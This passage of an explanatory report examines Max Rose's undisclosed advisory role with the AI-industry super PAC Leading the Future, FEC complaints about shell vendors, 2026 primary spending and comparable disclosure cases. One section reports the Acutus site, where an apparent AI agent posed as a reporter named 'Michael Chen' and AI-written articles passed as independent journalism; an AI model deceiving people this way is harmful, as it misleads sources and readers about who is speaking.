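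Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and use addresses at mailbox businesses in Nevada. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company and no clients outside the network. The committees still reported paying them for a wide range of work. The entries for Lantern include polling, research, television and print advertising, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. One payment of $13,500 has no stated purpose.

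Campaign Legal Center argues that new companies with no public presence could not have done all this themselves, and that they were passing the money to established firms. If so, it says, the new companies do not meet the conditions in the Mondale opinion, and the committees should have named the firms that did the work. In the center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, its lawyer Saurav Ghosh suggests that vendors may have wanted to avoid criticism for opposing AI regulation or for working with a group that supports both parties. This is speculation, but the second motive is plausible because political consultants usually work for only one party.

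Three earlier FEC cases support the centre's reading of the law. In one, Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign used one of its vendors to pay Kent Sorenson, an Iowa state senator, for his support. The FEC concluded that the campaign should have reported Sorenson as the real recipient, because he did no work for the vendor and took no direction from it. The same reasoning would apply to any super PAC that used a vendor just to pass money to an adviser.

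But the evidence in those cases was more direct. In Bachmann's case, the vendor's owner held a position in her campaign, and in another, the candidate admitted using a vendor to hide a payment. The new complaint names nobody who works for both a super PAC and its vendor, and it acknowledges that public records do not show whether the two companies have their own staff. It relies on the dates, the addresses and the lack of other clients. These justify asking questions, but an established advertising firm might also create a separate company for one sensitive client.

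The FEC has also split on the issue. In 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about a pro-Trump committee, partly because they thought the duty to disclose applied only when a vendor merely passed the money on. The centre calls that view legally flawed, and its court challenge to the dismissal was still pending when it filed the new complaint.

By late October, the amount the network had routed through new Delaware companies had grown to more than $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's findings. Bot Mutiny also noted that Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment. Any formal reply to the FEC would normally stay confidential until the case closed.

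The FEC could not act on the complaint when it arrived because approving an investigation takes four commissioners, and the FEC had only two for most of 2026. By 7 December it had lacked a quorum for 19 months and had more than 300 enforcement matters waiting, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would bring the number of commissioners back to four. A Senate committee had advanced them on a party-line vote the week before, according to *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026).

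The FEC has only four members, and all of them would have to agree before it could open an investigation. About a third of the pending cases are close to the five-year limit for civil penalties, but this one is not, because the first payments date from December 2025. A decision to investigate would mean only that the FEC had found "reason to believe" there had been a violation.

### Newsroom rules

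Journalistic codes address the complaint about Rose more directly, because they are meant to help audiences judge what they hear. The Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics tells reporters and editors to identify sources clearly and give the public as much information as possible about the sources' reliability and motives. This duty falls on the journalist, and the society says its code is not legally enforceable.

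Under the BBC's more specific 2019 editorial guidelines, producers should not assume that outside contributors are unbiased, and should tell the audience about their affiliations and funding when relevant. This applies whether or not the contributor is paid, so an unpaid position at a lobby group could also need a mention. The guidelines do not bind American channels, but they are a useful standard for comparison.

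American networks' conflict rules tend to focus on their own staff. In 2010 MSNBC, as MS NOW was then called, briefly suspended host Keith Olbermann for giving money to three Democratic candidates without the approval that NBC News policy required. A channel can write disclosure terms into a paid commentator's contract, but it has to ask an unpaid guest to disclose conflicts. Goldstein calls Rose a frequent guest and does not say that MS NOW paid him.

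Cable news channels have often failed to ask guests about conflicts of interest or to disclose them to viewers. In 2010, Sebastian Jones reported in The Nation that at least 75 lobbyists, public relations representatives and corporate officials had appeared on cable news channels, including MSNBC, since 2007 without any disclosure of the interests that paid them. If Rose's role went unmentioned in 2026, that would fit this long-standing pattern.

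Op-ed editors commonly ask outside writers about financial or professional interests in their subject and put the relevant ones in the author line. Writers are responsible for answering fully, and editors for asking and printing what readers need. Goldstein does not say whether the Washington Reporter has such a policy.

Guests and contributors have few written rules of their own. The Public Relations Society of America tells its members to reveal the sponsors of the causes they represent, but its code binds only members, and Rose is not known to be one. Guests still have an ordinary duty to be candid. A guest knows about all his own jobs and a producer may not, so the guest should mention a relevant one without being asked.

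By that standard, if Rose was already advising Leading the Future when he wrote the op-ed, he should have told the Washington Reporter, and its editors should have told readers. The two quoted MS NOW interviews were about Democratic politics, so the interest that most needed mentioning was his job at VoteVets, and the channel should have made sure viewers knew about it.

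## Did Rose's two roles overlap in the 2026 elections?

VoteVets and the Leading the Future network are not known to have supported the same Democrat in any 2026 race. In one North Carolina district, they favoured opposing candidates.

In Goldstein's article, Usamah Andrabi of Justice Democrats suggested an overlap, arguing that voters must now ask whether VoteVets' candidates "are also the choice of the pro-Trump AI lobby". Goldstein acknowledged that the two groups "haven't yet lined up on the same side in a Democratic race". The article came out on 31 August, before some primaries and the general election.

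### The candidates each group supported

Think Big, the network's super PAC for Democratic races, had reported $18.79 million in independent expenditures by 1 December. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), which draws on FEC filings, lists 16 candidates the super PAC supported and one, Alex Bores, whom it opposed. The list does not include Luke Bronin or Cait Conley, the two VoteVets candidates Goldstein discusses.

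VoteVets' sums in the table come from notices it filed shortly before each primary, so its final totals may be higher.

| Race | VoteVets | Leading the Future network | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut 1 | Supported Luke Bronin: $1.04 million by 5 August | No Think Big spending | Bronin won |
| New York 17 | Supported Cait Conley: $827,000 by 10 June | No Think Big spending | Conley won with about 48% |
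| Massachusetts 6 | No known spending | Supported Dan Koh: $705,000 | Koh won with about 41% |
| New York 12 | No known spending | Opposed Alex Bores: $8.16 million | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| North Carolina 1 | Endorsed Don Davis, a Democrat | Supported Laurie Buckhout, a Republican: $509,000 | Buckhout won the Republican primary |

VoteVets reported spending $1,039,964 on Bronin's race in an FEC notice of 5 August, and $826,880 on Conley's in a notice of 10 June. The total, $1.87 million, is a little short of Goldstein's "millions of dollars", though VoteVets may have passed $2 million in the final days. It spent more on each of two other candidates, whom Goldstein does not mention. It had reported $2.02 million for Maura Sullivan in New Hampshire's 1st district by late August, and $1.70 million for Josh Turek, a Senate candidate in Iowa, by April. Think Big spent nothing on either.

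VoteVets was the first outside group to spend money on the Connecticut race, according to *Veterans group gives Bronin a boost on airwaves ahead of primary* (Hagen, 2026). Two new super PACs soon followed with mailers, one calling Bronin "battery-powered by billionaires" and the other attacking the incumbent, John Larson (CT Mirror, 2026). Citation Needed does not list either super PAC among Leading the Future's committees.

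Goldstein writes that VoteVets' money helped Bronin and Conley beat "progressive opponents". This is only partly right for Conley, whose nearest rival was Beth Davidson, a county legislator who took 31% of the vote. Effie Phillips-Staley, the candidate WAMC (2026) described as progressive, took just over 15%.

The Massachusetts primary took place the day after Goldstein's article appeared. With 96% of votes counted, Koh had 41% and his closest rival, Tram Nguyen, 29.5%, according to GBH (2026). Think Big's money may have helped Koh, but he had also raised about $4.7 million himself, more than anyone else in the race, and CommonWealth Beacon noted endorsements from Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and the state's main union federation. GBH reported that Nguyen had more momentum at the end, with late support from the Boston Globe's editorial board and the state attorney general. Ballotpedia's *Dan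 Koh defeats four others in Democratic primary* lists the central issues as affordability, opposition to Trump and the candidates' experience.

VoteVets was also involved in Massachusetts, but in the Senate race. It endorsed Seth Moulton, who gave up this House seat to challenge Senator Ed Markey, according to My Backyard News' *VoteVets PAC Endorses Seth Moulton for MA Senate* (2026). There is no sign that it took a side in the race to replace him.

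The two groups supported different candidates in the autumn. None of the four House candidates VoteVets endorsed in September is on Think Big's list. In October, VoteVets (2026), in *Clobbered*, asked for donations to four veterans trying to win Republican seats in South Carolina, Kentucky, Florida and Colorado. None of them is on the list either.

Jimmy Panetta, a California congressman, comes closest to being a shared candidate. Think Big spent $599,280 on him. He is one of the Democratic veterans in Congress, according to Office of Rep. Jimmy Panetta's *Rep. Panetta Joins Congressional Veterans in Demanding Transparency on Iran War Casualties* (2026). There is no sign that VoteVets endorsed him or spent money on him in 2026, though an endorsement would be unsurprising and would create a technical overlap.

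The two groups did back opposing candidates in North Carolina's 1st district. In February, American Mission, the network's Republican super PAC, spent $509,067 on Laurie Buckhout, a retired Army colonel, according to Transformer. She won her primary by five points. Cardinal & Pine lists VoteVets among the endorsers of her Democratic opponent, Don Davis, and VoteVets released an advertisement for the district in October. VoteVets also advertised that month in Montana's 1st district. American Mission had spent about $36,000 there on Aaron Flint, a Republican, according to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that campaigns against the network.

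These races suggest a different conflict from the one Andrabi described. Someone who donates to VoteVets to elect Democrats might object that one of its advisers also helps a network that promotes Republicans in the same districts. But Rose may not have joined Leading the Future by February, and nothing connects him to American Mission's choices.

The lack of shared candidates is also weaker evidence of independence than it looks. Eleven of the 16 Democrats Think Big supported were sitting House members, while VoteVets put most of its known money into people trying to win a seat for the first time. With such different strategies, the groups would rarely choose the same candidate, whether or not they shared an adviser.

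### The New York 12 primary

Think Big spent 43% of its money on one Manhattan primary. Alex Bores, a state assemblymember and former Palantir employee, was running for the seat Jerry Nadler was leaving. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to have safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weakened version in December 2025. Newsday (2026) attributed the campaign against Bores to anger over the act.

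Think Big reported its first spending against Bores on 10 December 2025, and the entries in Transformer's tracker through the end of March add up to about $2.4 million. A $326,000 advertisement in January attacked his work at Palantir, a data company that many Democrats distrust, although the donors to Think Big's network include Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders. City & State New York (2026) reported that Bores sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter saying the advertisement made false statements, but that the super PAC did not back down.

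The network avoided AI in other races as well. The Texas Tribune (2026) found no explicit reference to AI in American Mission's advertisement for Chris Gober, which mentioned only technology investment to "defeat China". Results in these races are therefore weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation.

Bores also had wealthy supporters. By early June, Transformer had counted $5.50 million spent supporting him and $4.17 million spent opposing him. Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of the rival Public First network, spent the most in support, at $3.01 million. Two other super PACs, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, spent $1.90 million and about $582,000.

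Far more was spent for Bores than against him in the last week. The entries for 15 to 22 June in Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* total about $4.0 million for him and $71,000 against him. Guardrails Alliance, funded in part by teachers' unions and the Working Families Party, joined in on 18 June, spending $250,000 on two videos about the AI billionaires trying to stop him, according to *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026).

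*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) put final spending at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him. The $19 million figure may be too high, because Citation Needed lists several payments by Jobs and Democracy PAC with the same amount, purpose and date, and some could be duplicates.

Micah Lasher, another state assemblymember, won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Think Big had spent more than $8 million against Bores, who backed the RAISE Act, but Lasher had co-sponsored the same law and also supported a moratorium on building data centres. No AI company had spent heavily on Lasher. In his victory speech he told both sides, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

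Analysts disagree about the effect of the money. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, thinks the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. Calvin also pointed out that the super PAC did not celebrate the result. Asked about it, Josh Vlasto said only that the super PAC would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework.

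Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg it was too early to call either side's strategy a success or a failure. Rogelberg noted that Lasher had been expected to win and had received $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

Calvin's account explains why Bores became famous, but it can't isolate the effect of the attacks. Many state legislators start a congressional race with low poll numbers because few voters know them. Bores also rose while his allies were spending millions on him, although much of that money might never have arrived if Think Big hadn't attacked him. If he lost by only a few thousand votes, $8 million of hostile advertising could have caused his defeat, even if it also raised his profile. Separating these effects would take polling that compared similar voters who had and had not seen the advertisements.

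AI may also have mattered less to voters than to donors. Rogelberg cited a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, even after a large rise in importance. In mid-July, Axios wrote that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

The network may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about who won this seat. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) argued that the result would show other politicians "whether AI can be checked at all". Kovacevich agreed that such spending is partly meant as a signal. The signal was mixed, since Bores, the best-known advocate of AI regulation, lost, but the winner had supported the same law. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a similar law might still notice that Bores faced $8 million in attacks.

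The Times reported Rose's role at Leading the Future about three weeks before this primary, so he was probably advising the group during the campaign. No source reports that he worked on the effort against Bores, or that VoteVets took part in the race.

### Stephen Mandel and VoteVets' other donors

Goldstein also writes that the two organisations' "billionaire donors share financial interests". Goldstein's example is Stephen Mandel, a hedge fund executive who is among VoteVets' largest individual donors in 2026 and whose portfolio is, according to Goldstein, heavily invested in AI data centres. Goldstein does not say how much Mandel donated or name the investments.

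Such investments would give Mandel a reason to want the AI boom to continue, but they don't show that he gave because of AI or asked VoteVets for anything. Shares in AI and data centre companies were so common by 2026 that many large donors from finance would have had a similar interest. Mandel is also not among Leading the Future's named donors. The link would be much stronger if a donor had funded both groups or attached conditions to a gift.

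VoteVets' financial ties to the Democratic leadership are better documented. Washington Examiner's *Veterans group backing Iowa Democrat’s Senate bid is bankrolled by Schumer-aligned PAC* (2026) reported that Senate Majority PAC, a super PAC close to Chuck Schumer, had long funded the group. According to the Examiner, a conservative outlet, VoteVets was then spending heavily on Turek, a Schumer recruit who is not a veteran. VoteVets had departed from its usual purpose to help a candidate favoured by a major donor's allies. A similar exception for a candidate favoured by Leading the Future would be good evidence for Andrabi's suspicion, but there is no known case.

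Another donor connects VoteVets to the party's moderates. Larson for Congress, the website of Bronin's opponent, quotes a Lever article saying that a political committee of The Bench gave VoteVets $400,000 in May. The Lever describes The Bench as a billionaire-funded project of corporate Democratic consultants. Larson had an obvious reason to publicise the gift, and the quoted passage does not mention AI. The gift equals 2% of the $20 million that Goldstein says VoteVets had for the 2026 elections.

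VoteVets was also well funded before the AI network existed. ProPublica's *Votevets* shows that the group had $12.4 million on hand at the end of June 2025, two months before Leading the Future launched. VoteVets says it spent $50 million in the previous election cycle.

### What VoteVets and its candidates say about AI

VoteVets has said little about AI policy. Goldstein cites only one statement, in which the group opposed using "error-prone AI tools" to make up for staff cuts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. That objection is narrow, but it doesn't help companies that want to sell AI to the government.

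VoteVets does not mention AI in its reasons for supporting candidates either. When it announced its advertisements for Bronin, it praised his record on corruption and said Congress needed new leaders. Rose made the same case as its senior adviser. Hartford Business Journal's *Veterans group gives Bronin a boost on airwaves ahead of primary* quotes him saying that Bronin had spent his career "fighting for the underdog". The omission is less reassuring because AI super PACs do not campaign on AI themselves. Think Big attacked Bores over Palantir, so a group that quietly shared its aims might also campaign on other subjects.

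The candidates' own policies are a better test. Goldstein writes that several VoteVets candidates have taken "middle-of-the-road positions" on AI compared with their progressive counterparts, but does not name them or quote their policies.

Bronin's policy is detailed. In Luke Bronin for Congress' *Getting the Balance Right with Artificial Intelligence*, he calls for:

- a federal framework with clear standards for transparency and testing
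- more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models
- the GUARD Act, a bill that would bar minors from using chatbots and make chatbots disclose that they are not human
- stronger export controls on advanced chips
- government-grade security at AI labs, to prevent the theft of their models

Some of this would suit Leading the Future. Bronin wants the United States to keep its lead in AI, and "federal framework" is close to the network's own phrase. But he also wants new duties for AI companies, including security requirements. He praises Connecticut's new law protecting children, workers and whistleblowers, and says Congress should "build on" it. That sounds more like a minimum standard than a plan to override the states, although Bronin does not say whether states could set stricter rules. His position on that would be better evidence of how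 far he agrees with Leading the Future than the rest of the page is.

Whether Bronin is a moderate on AI depends on the issue. He is more cautious than Lasher on data centres, because he worries that they will raise electricity bills but does not propose a moratorium like the one Lasher supports. His proposals for model testing and lab security are closer to what AI safety groups want. Goldstein does not give the positions of Larson or the other two primary candidates, Jillian Gilchrest and Ruth Fortune, on these questions, which a fair comparison would require.

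The case about Conley is even weaker. She is a former Army officer and White House counterterrorism official, and CBS News describes her as a former national cybersecurity expert who spoke at a Politico conference on AI and technology in 2024. This background suggests that she knows the subject, but does not show whether she would let federal law override state AI laws. Goldstein does not compare Conley's AI policy with Davidson's or Phillips-Staley's.

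Even a proven difference would be weak evidence of influence, because VoteVets tends to support moderates, who may be more cautious about regulating any industry. The group could therefore support Democrats who favour light AI regulation without considering AI.

### Two clients, or one agenda?

Critics can still make a reasonable case for concern. As a senior adviser to VoteVets, Rose may have some say in which Democrats it supports. Leading the Future seeks allies in both parties, but its name has become a liability in Democratic primaries. A respected veterans' group could help a candidate without attracting the same hostility. Goldstein also reports that Peter Kauffmann, VoteVets' vice chair, is the lead spokesperson for a lobbying campaign for banks and credit card companies. To a critic, Rose's second role looks like part of a pattern of VoteVets figures also working for industry interests.

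Kauffmann's job also supports the innocent explanation that people in politics often work for several clients at once. Rose could have advised Leading the Future on how to talk to Democrats while giving VoteVets separate advice about veterans. His title does not show that he chooses VoteVets' candidates, and Goldstein's phrase "under Rose's watch" may overstate his authority. Hartford Business Journal reported that VoteVets endorsed Bronin in January, but it is unclear whether Rose had joined Leading the Future by then.

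The innocent explanation fits the known spending better, because if the critics were right, that spending should include at least some favours for candidates the AI industry wanted. But public records would miss much of what worries the critics. Rose could have passed on information or discouraged VoteVets from supporting someone, and neither would appear in an FEC report.

VoteVets' notices for the Bronin, Conley, Sullivan and Turek races list five firms: Admire Media, Aisle 518 Strategies, Backstory Strategies, Targeted Platform Media and Trilogy Interactive. None of them is Lantern or Summit Ridge, the network's main vendors according to Campaign Legal Center's complaint. VoteVets and the network therefore shared no main contractor in those filings, but they may have shared subcontractors.

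Better evidence would have to come from inside the organisations. VoteVets may ask candidates about AI before endorsing them. If it added a question about overriding state AI laws soon after Rose joined Leading the Future, that would suggest his two roles overlapped. A message from Rose recommending a candidate for reasons related to AI, or a decision to drop a veteran who favoured strict AI rules, would also suggest overlap. Records showing that Rose had no part in endorsements would be strong evidence against it.

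Money passing between the groups would be easier to trace. VoteVets has its own 501(c)(4), VoteVets Action Fund, which could legally accept a grant from Build American AI. No such grant is known. Build American AI would have to name the recipient of any 2026 grant of more than $5,000 in its tax return for that year, which would normally become public in 2027.

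## How does the case compare with other undisclosed interests in the AI debate?

People on both sides of the AI debate have not disclosed interests that their audiences would have wanted to know about. Rose's case is closest to that of Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator who praised the government's AI policy on CNN while working for a law firm with AI clients. Other cases went much further, including a campaign of paid influencer posts and a news site with an invented reporter.

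### Sinema's CNN interview

Sinema represented Arizona as a Democrat and later as an independent, and left the Senate in January 2025. According to Jacobin's *Kyrsten Sinema Pivots to Crypto* (2025), she announced that month that she would advise Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that had given her nearly $10,000 while she was in Congress. She also became a senior adviser at Hogan Lovells, an international law firm that lobbies for AI companies.

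In September 2025 Jake Tapper interviewed Kyrsten Sinema on CNN about psychedelic medicine and the regulation of AI and cryptocurrency. Revolving Door Project's *CNN Allows Sinema Skate Through Recent Tapper Segment* (2025), a blog post by a group that monitors corporate influence on government, says Tapper's introduction mentioned neither job. He told viewers she would discuss causes "about which she is passionate".

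Sinema then said the Trump administration was "knocking it out of the park" on AI, and praised David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI and crypto policy. When Hogan Lovells hired her, it had said she would help clients with both subjects. She had also co-written a favourable report on the administration's AI policy for the firm's website, and the report ended by inviting companies to get in touch.

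Sinema disclosed some of her AI ties to Tapper, saying that she was "working with" a company that uses AI to find new uses for existing drugs and partnering with OpenAI on charitable work for children with learning disabilities. Neither remark revealed that her employer represented AI companies. The Revolving Door Project's account includes no response from CNN or Sinema, so it is unclear what Tapper's producers knew.

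Sinema's omission on television was more serious than Rose's, because she praised policies that affected her employer's clients. Rose's op-ed on AI is more comparable to her appearance than his quoted interviews are. CNN also had less excuse than MS NOW, because Sinema and Hogan Lovells had both announced her jobs months earlier, while a newspaper report revealed Rose's role.

Sinema was more open in a later appearance on another channel, Fox Business. The Advocate reports that she promoted her AI industry coalition and its "hand in glove" relationship with the administration.

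### Lobbyists on cable news before the AI boom

Former politicians were commenting publicly without disclosing their financial interests long before the AI industry had a super PAC. *The Media-Lobbying Complex*, a 2010 investigation by The Nation of cable guests' undisclosed corporate ties, describes several close parallels. In December 2009, Tom Ridge, a former governor of Pennsylvania, told MSNBC viewers that the White House should "create nuclear power plants". He had received $530,659 since 2005 for serving on the board of Exelon, the country's largest nuclear power company.

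Dick Gephardt, a former Democratic leader in the House, told MSNBC that a government-run health insurance option was "not essential". The host had asked for Gephardt's view as an observer and did not mention that Gephardt's lobbying firm advised insurance and drug companies.

The investigation also explains how these omissions happen. Jeff Cohen, who had worked at MSNBC, said regular guests "get introduced the way they want to be introduced", usually by an office they once held. Aaron Brown, a former CNN host, blamed young bookers who work under pressure and are unlikely to ask about conflicts of interest. But some guests had told the channels about their interests. Terry Holt, a lobbyist for health insurers, said he saw it as his duty to tell news organisations about his work and let them judge, yet CNN once left it out. A missing disclosure on MS NOW therefore doesn't prove that Rose hid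 anything from its staff.

Under the 1998 guidelines MSNBC shared with NBC, it was "essential that our viewers understand the particular perspective of all guests", paid or unpaid. David McCormick, the NBC News ombudsman, told The Nation that the network relied on guests to report conflicts and was not perfect about disclosing them. The Nation judged MSNBC's record the worst in cable news. The channel has since left NBC, so the guidelines may no longer apply.

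### Build American AI's influencer campaign

Build American AI, the Leading the Future network's 501(c)(4), spread its message through people with no obvious connection to the AI industry. Taylor Lorenz revealed the campaign in WIRED in May 2026, after SM4, the marketing agency running it, invited Lorenz to take part. Several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the network, quotes the article at length in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026).

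Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. An SM4 staff member said the client wanted the influencers to talk about "why beating China is so important". In one sample script, the speaker declared "I'm Team USA!!!" and worried that China could get "personal data from me and my kids" and take American jobs.

The campaign began with women who posted about family and lifestyle for left-leaning audiences. Build American AI then asked for left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who posted about lifestyle. A former Democratic congressman could similarly help the industry by persuading people who would distrust the same message from a technology investor.

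Two parenting influencers, one with 412,000 Instagram followers, labelled their posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser, so their followers could not tell that the money came from a group connected to a super PAC. Neither influencer responded to WIRED. Conventional political advertising is easier to trace. Koltai, for example, found Think Big's videos under its own name in Google's public archive of political advertisements.

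The original source of the money is also in dispute. OpenAI told WIRED that it had "not provided funding or any other support" to Build American AI or Leading the Future, according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry. In June, however, Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, told a reporter by text message that four entities were funding his project and "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI continued to deny it. Leamer may have been referring loosely to Greg Brockman, whose donations the company describes as personal. Outsiders can't check because the group's donor list is private.

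In November, Philip Dowdell described a larger operation in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* The article appeared in Model Republic, which is run by the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies. He found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably received money to share articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. Most of the posts carried no label. Shared tracking links connected at least two dozen AI-related campaigns to a marketing company called Urban Legend, which declined to comment.

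Dowdell found only one post that was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted Nvidia's chip sales to China or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke". The Leading the Future network is unlikely to have paid for the attacks on OpenAI, because OpenAI's president was one of the network's largest donors. The tracking links are good evidence of who organised the campaigns, but they do not identify the clients.

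### Acutus

The Wire by Acutus, which looked like a small news site and promised "independent reporting", probably had no reporters. For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (April 2026), Johnston examined the 94 articles the site had published since its launch in late December. An AI-detection program classified 69% of them as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly AI-generated.

The site's code is stronger evidence than the results of detection programs, which can make mistakes. Johnston, who works for the Midas Project, found a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and references to an "AI interviewer". The site's automated reviewer had marked 42 articles as needing revision, but the operators published them anyway.

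Acutus also contacted real people. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI received an email from a "Michael Chen", who wanted comments on a Tennessee AI bill and would accept only written answers. Johnston could find no such reporter and concluded that Chen was probably an AI agent. In *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, describes an email it received from Chen. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, gave Acutus his views on hiring and later described Acutus as the work of independent journalists.

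Johnston's case for a link to Leading the Future had several steps:

- Only four posts on X had linked to Acutus, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them.
- Acutus articles often matched the interests of Novus's clients, and one quoted Hynes without mentioning any connection.
- Novus listed Targeted Victory, the firm run by Leading the Future's co-leader Zac Moffatt, as a client.

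None of this shows that the super PAC funded Acutus. About 15% of the site's articles were on AI, and the rest covered subjects such as pharmacy reform and Senate races, so it probably served several clients. Johnston introduced the conclusion with "If I'm right", and Futurism called the evidence "not a smoking gun". Other critics were less careful. The Tech Oversight Project said in a release that Leading the Future "was behind" the site, and PauseAI described a trail leading back to OpenAI.

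Leading the Future confirmed part of the link to Acutus, saying in a statement quoted by Obsolete that a "third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and that it had ended the vendor's engagement. It remains unproven that the super PAC ordered any articles, knew about the site or paid for its work. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also distanced itself from Acutus, and that the site had attracted almost no readers and had published nothing new since Johnston's article.

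Lorenz and Johnston later investigated two anonymous X accounts. One mocked people who worry about AI, and the other, "John Doomer", presented itself as an extreme opponent of AI and posted violent images. According to Obsolete, the two reporters connected both accounts to Build American AI. The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* claims in its headline that the super PAC funded such accounts, but its summary of the evidence ties them only to "people connected to" the group.

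### Reporters funded by AI critics

AI's critics have also faced a complaint about disclosure. In the autumn of 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. Tani (2025), in the Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who paid the reporter.

The money came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms for several months. The NBC article mentioned the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, without telling readers that the institute is one of the center's funders. After OpenAI complained, NBC added a note to the article without drawing attention to the change.

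Tani reported that OpenAI objected to the funding and not the reporting. The company declined to comment publicly. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said the center "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" and accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media said the fellows answered to editors in the newsrooms where they worked.

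Another Tarbell funder, Coefficient Giving, also denied any role in coverage decisions. The foundation was set up to manage the wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has ties to Anthropic. It drew a similar complaint in 2023 under its former name, Open Philanthropy, when Politico reported that a group the foundation had "effectively created" was funding fellows who worked on AI in Democratic Senate offices.

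OpenAI had a fair point about disclosure, because readers had a right to know that part of the reporter's funding could be traced to an organisation named in the story. But the conflict was indirect, since the institute funded the center and not the reporter, and NBC's editors controlled the article. Readers can also check a news report against documents and other people's accounts, which is harder with a commentator's opinion. Tani concluded that editors should think twice about accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view on AI, and disclosed that Semafor itself had briefly had a Tarbell fellow.

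Transformer, which covers both super PAC networks, is also a Tarbell project. It clearly discloses its publisher by describing itself as an "editorially-independent project" of the center, but a reader has to look further to learn who funds Tarbell.

### Public First

Public First, the main rival to the Leading the Future network, also takes money from the AI industry. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) in the Public First network. The group supports candidates of both parties who want AI regulation and pledged to spend $50 million in the 2026 elections. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, put the two networks' combined primary spending at $50.7 million.

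Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules, but it would also have to compete under them, and regulation can hurt some companies more than others. Voters therefore have as much reason to know about Anthropic's gift as about Andreessen Horowitz's. Anthropic announced its own gift to Public First Action, but the group can keep its other donors private, as Build American AI can.

The network's leaders are open about their roles. Brad Carson founded it with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* identifies Carson as Public First's founder and quotes him on its strategy, so readers know which side he represents.

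But Leading the Future's two leaders are just as open about theirs. The fair comparison for Rose would be someone who advises Public First while appearing in the media under another title. No such case is known, but that is only weak evidence that none exists, because neither network is known to publish a full list of its advisers.

### How Rose's case differs

| Case | Who engaged or paid whom | What the audience was told | How it came out | Response |
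|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Rose | Advised Leading the Future; pay unknown | Nothing about the role, according to Goldstein | The New York Times reported the role, and Goldstein the lack of disclosure | No reply to Goldstein |
| Kyrsten Sinema | Worked for Hogan Lovells and Coinbase | Brief mentions of two AI projects, but neither job | Revolving Door Project compared the interview with her public announcements | None known |
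| Influencers | Build American AI paid them through an agency | "Advertisement", with no sponsor named | The agency approached a reporter | Two influencers did not reply |
| Acutus | A Leading the Future vendor used the site; who paid is unproven | "Independent reporting" | A target passed on a suspicious email | Leading the Future denied knowledge and dropped the vendor |
| NBC News article | The Tarbell Center funded the reporter | Nothing at first | OpenAI complained to NBC | NBC added a note; Tarbell defended its independence |

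Much of Rose's case is ordinary. Former politicians often advise an industry and then appear on television under another title, and for decades channels have failed to mention such work. A critic, rival or outside reporter often points out the omission.

Rose's case is unusual partly because he advised a group, Leading the Future, that tries to influence elections as well as policy, and elections were the subject of his quoted interviews. Sinema, Ridge and Gephardt had ties to companies that wanted favourable policies. Rose's job at VoteVets also seemed to explain his views, so viewers who knew about it had little reason to suspect another interest.

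There is also unusually little evidence about Rose. The Nation reported the exact amount Exelon had paid Ridge, and Lorenz had a sample script and the going rate for a video, but no such details about Rose are public.

An undisclosed advisory role also differs from paid content and fabricated journalism. Build American AI's influencers took money for particular posts, and Acutus sent out questions attributed to a reporter who almost certainly did not exist. There is no evidence that Rose did anything similar, and he may believe everything he has said about AI, whether or not Leading the Future pays him.

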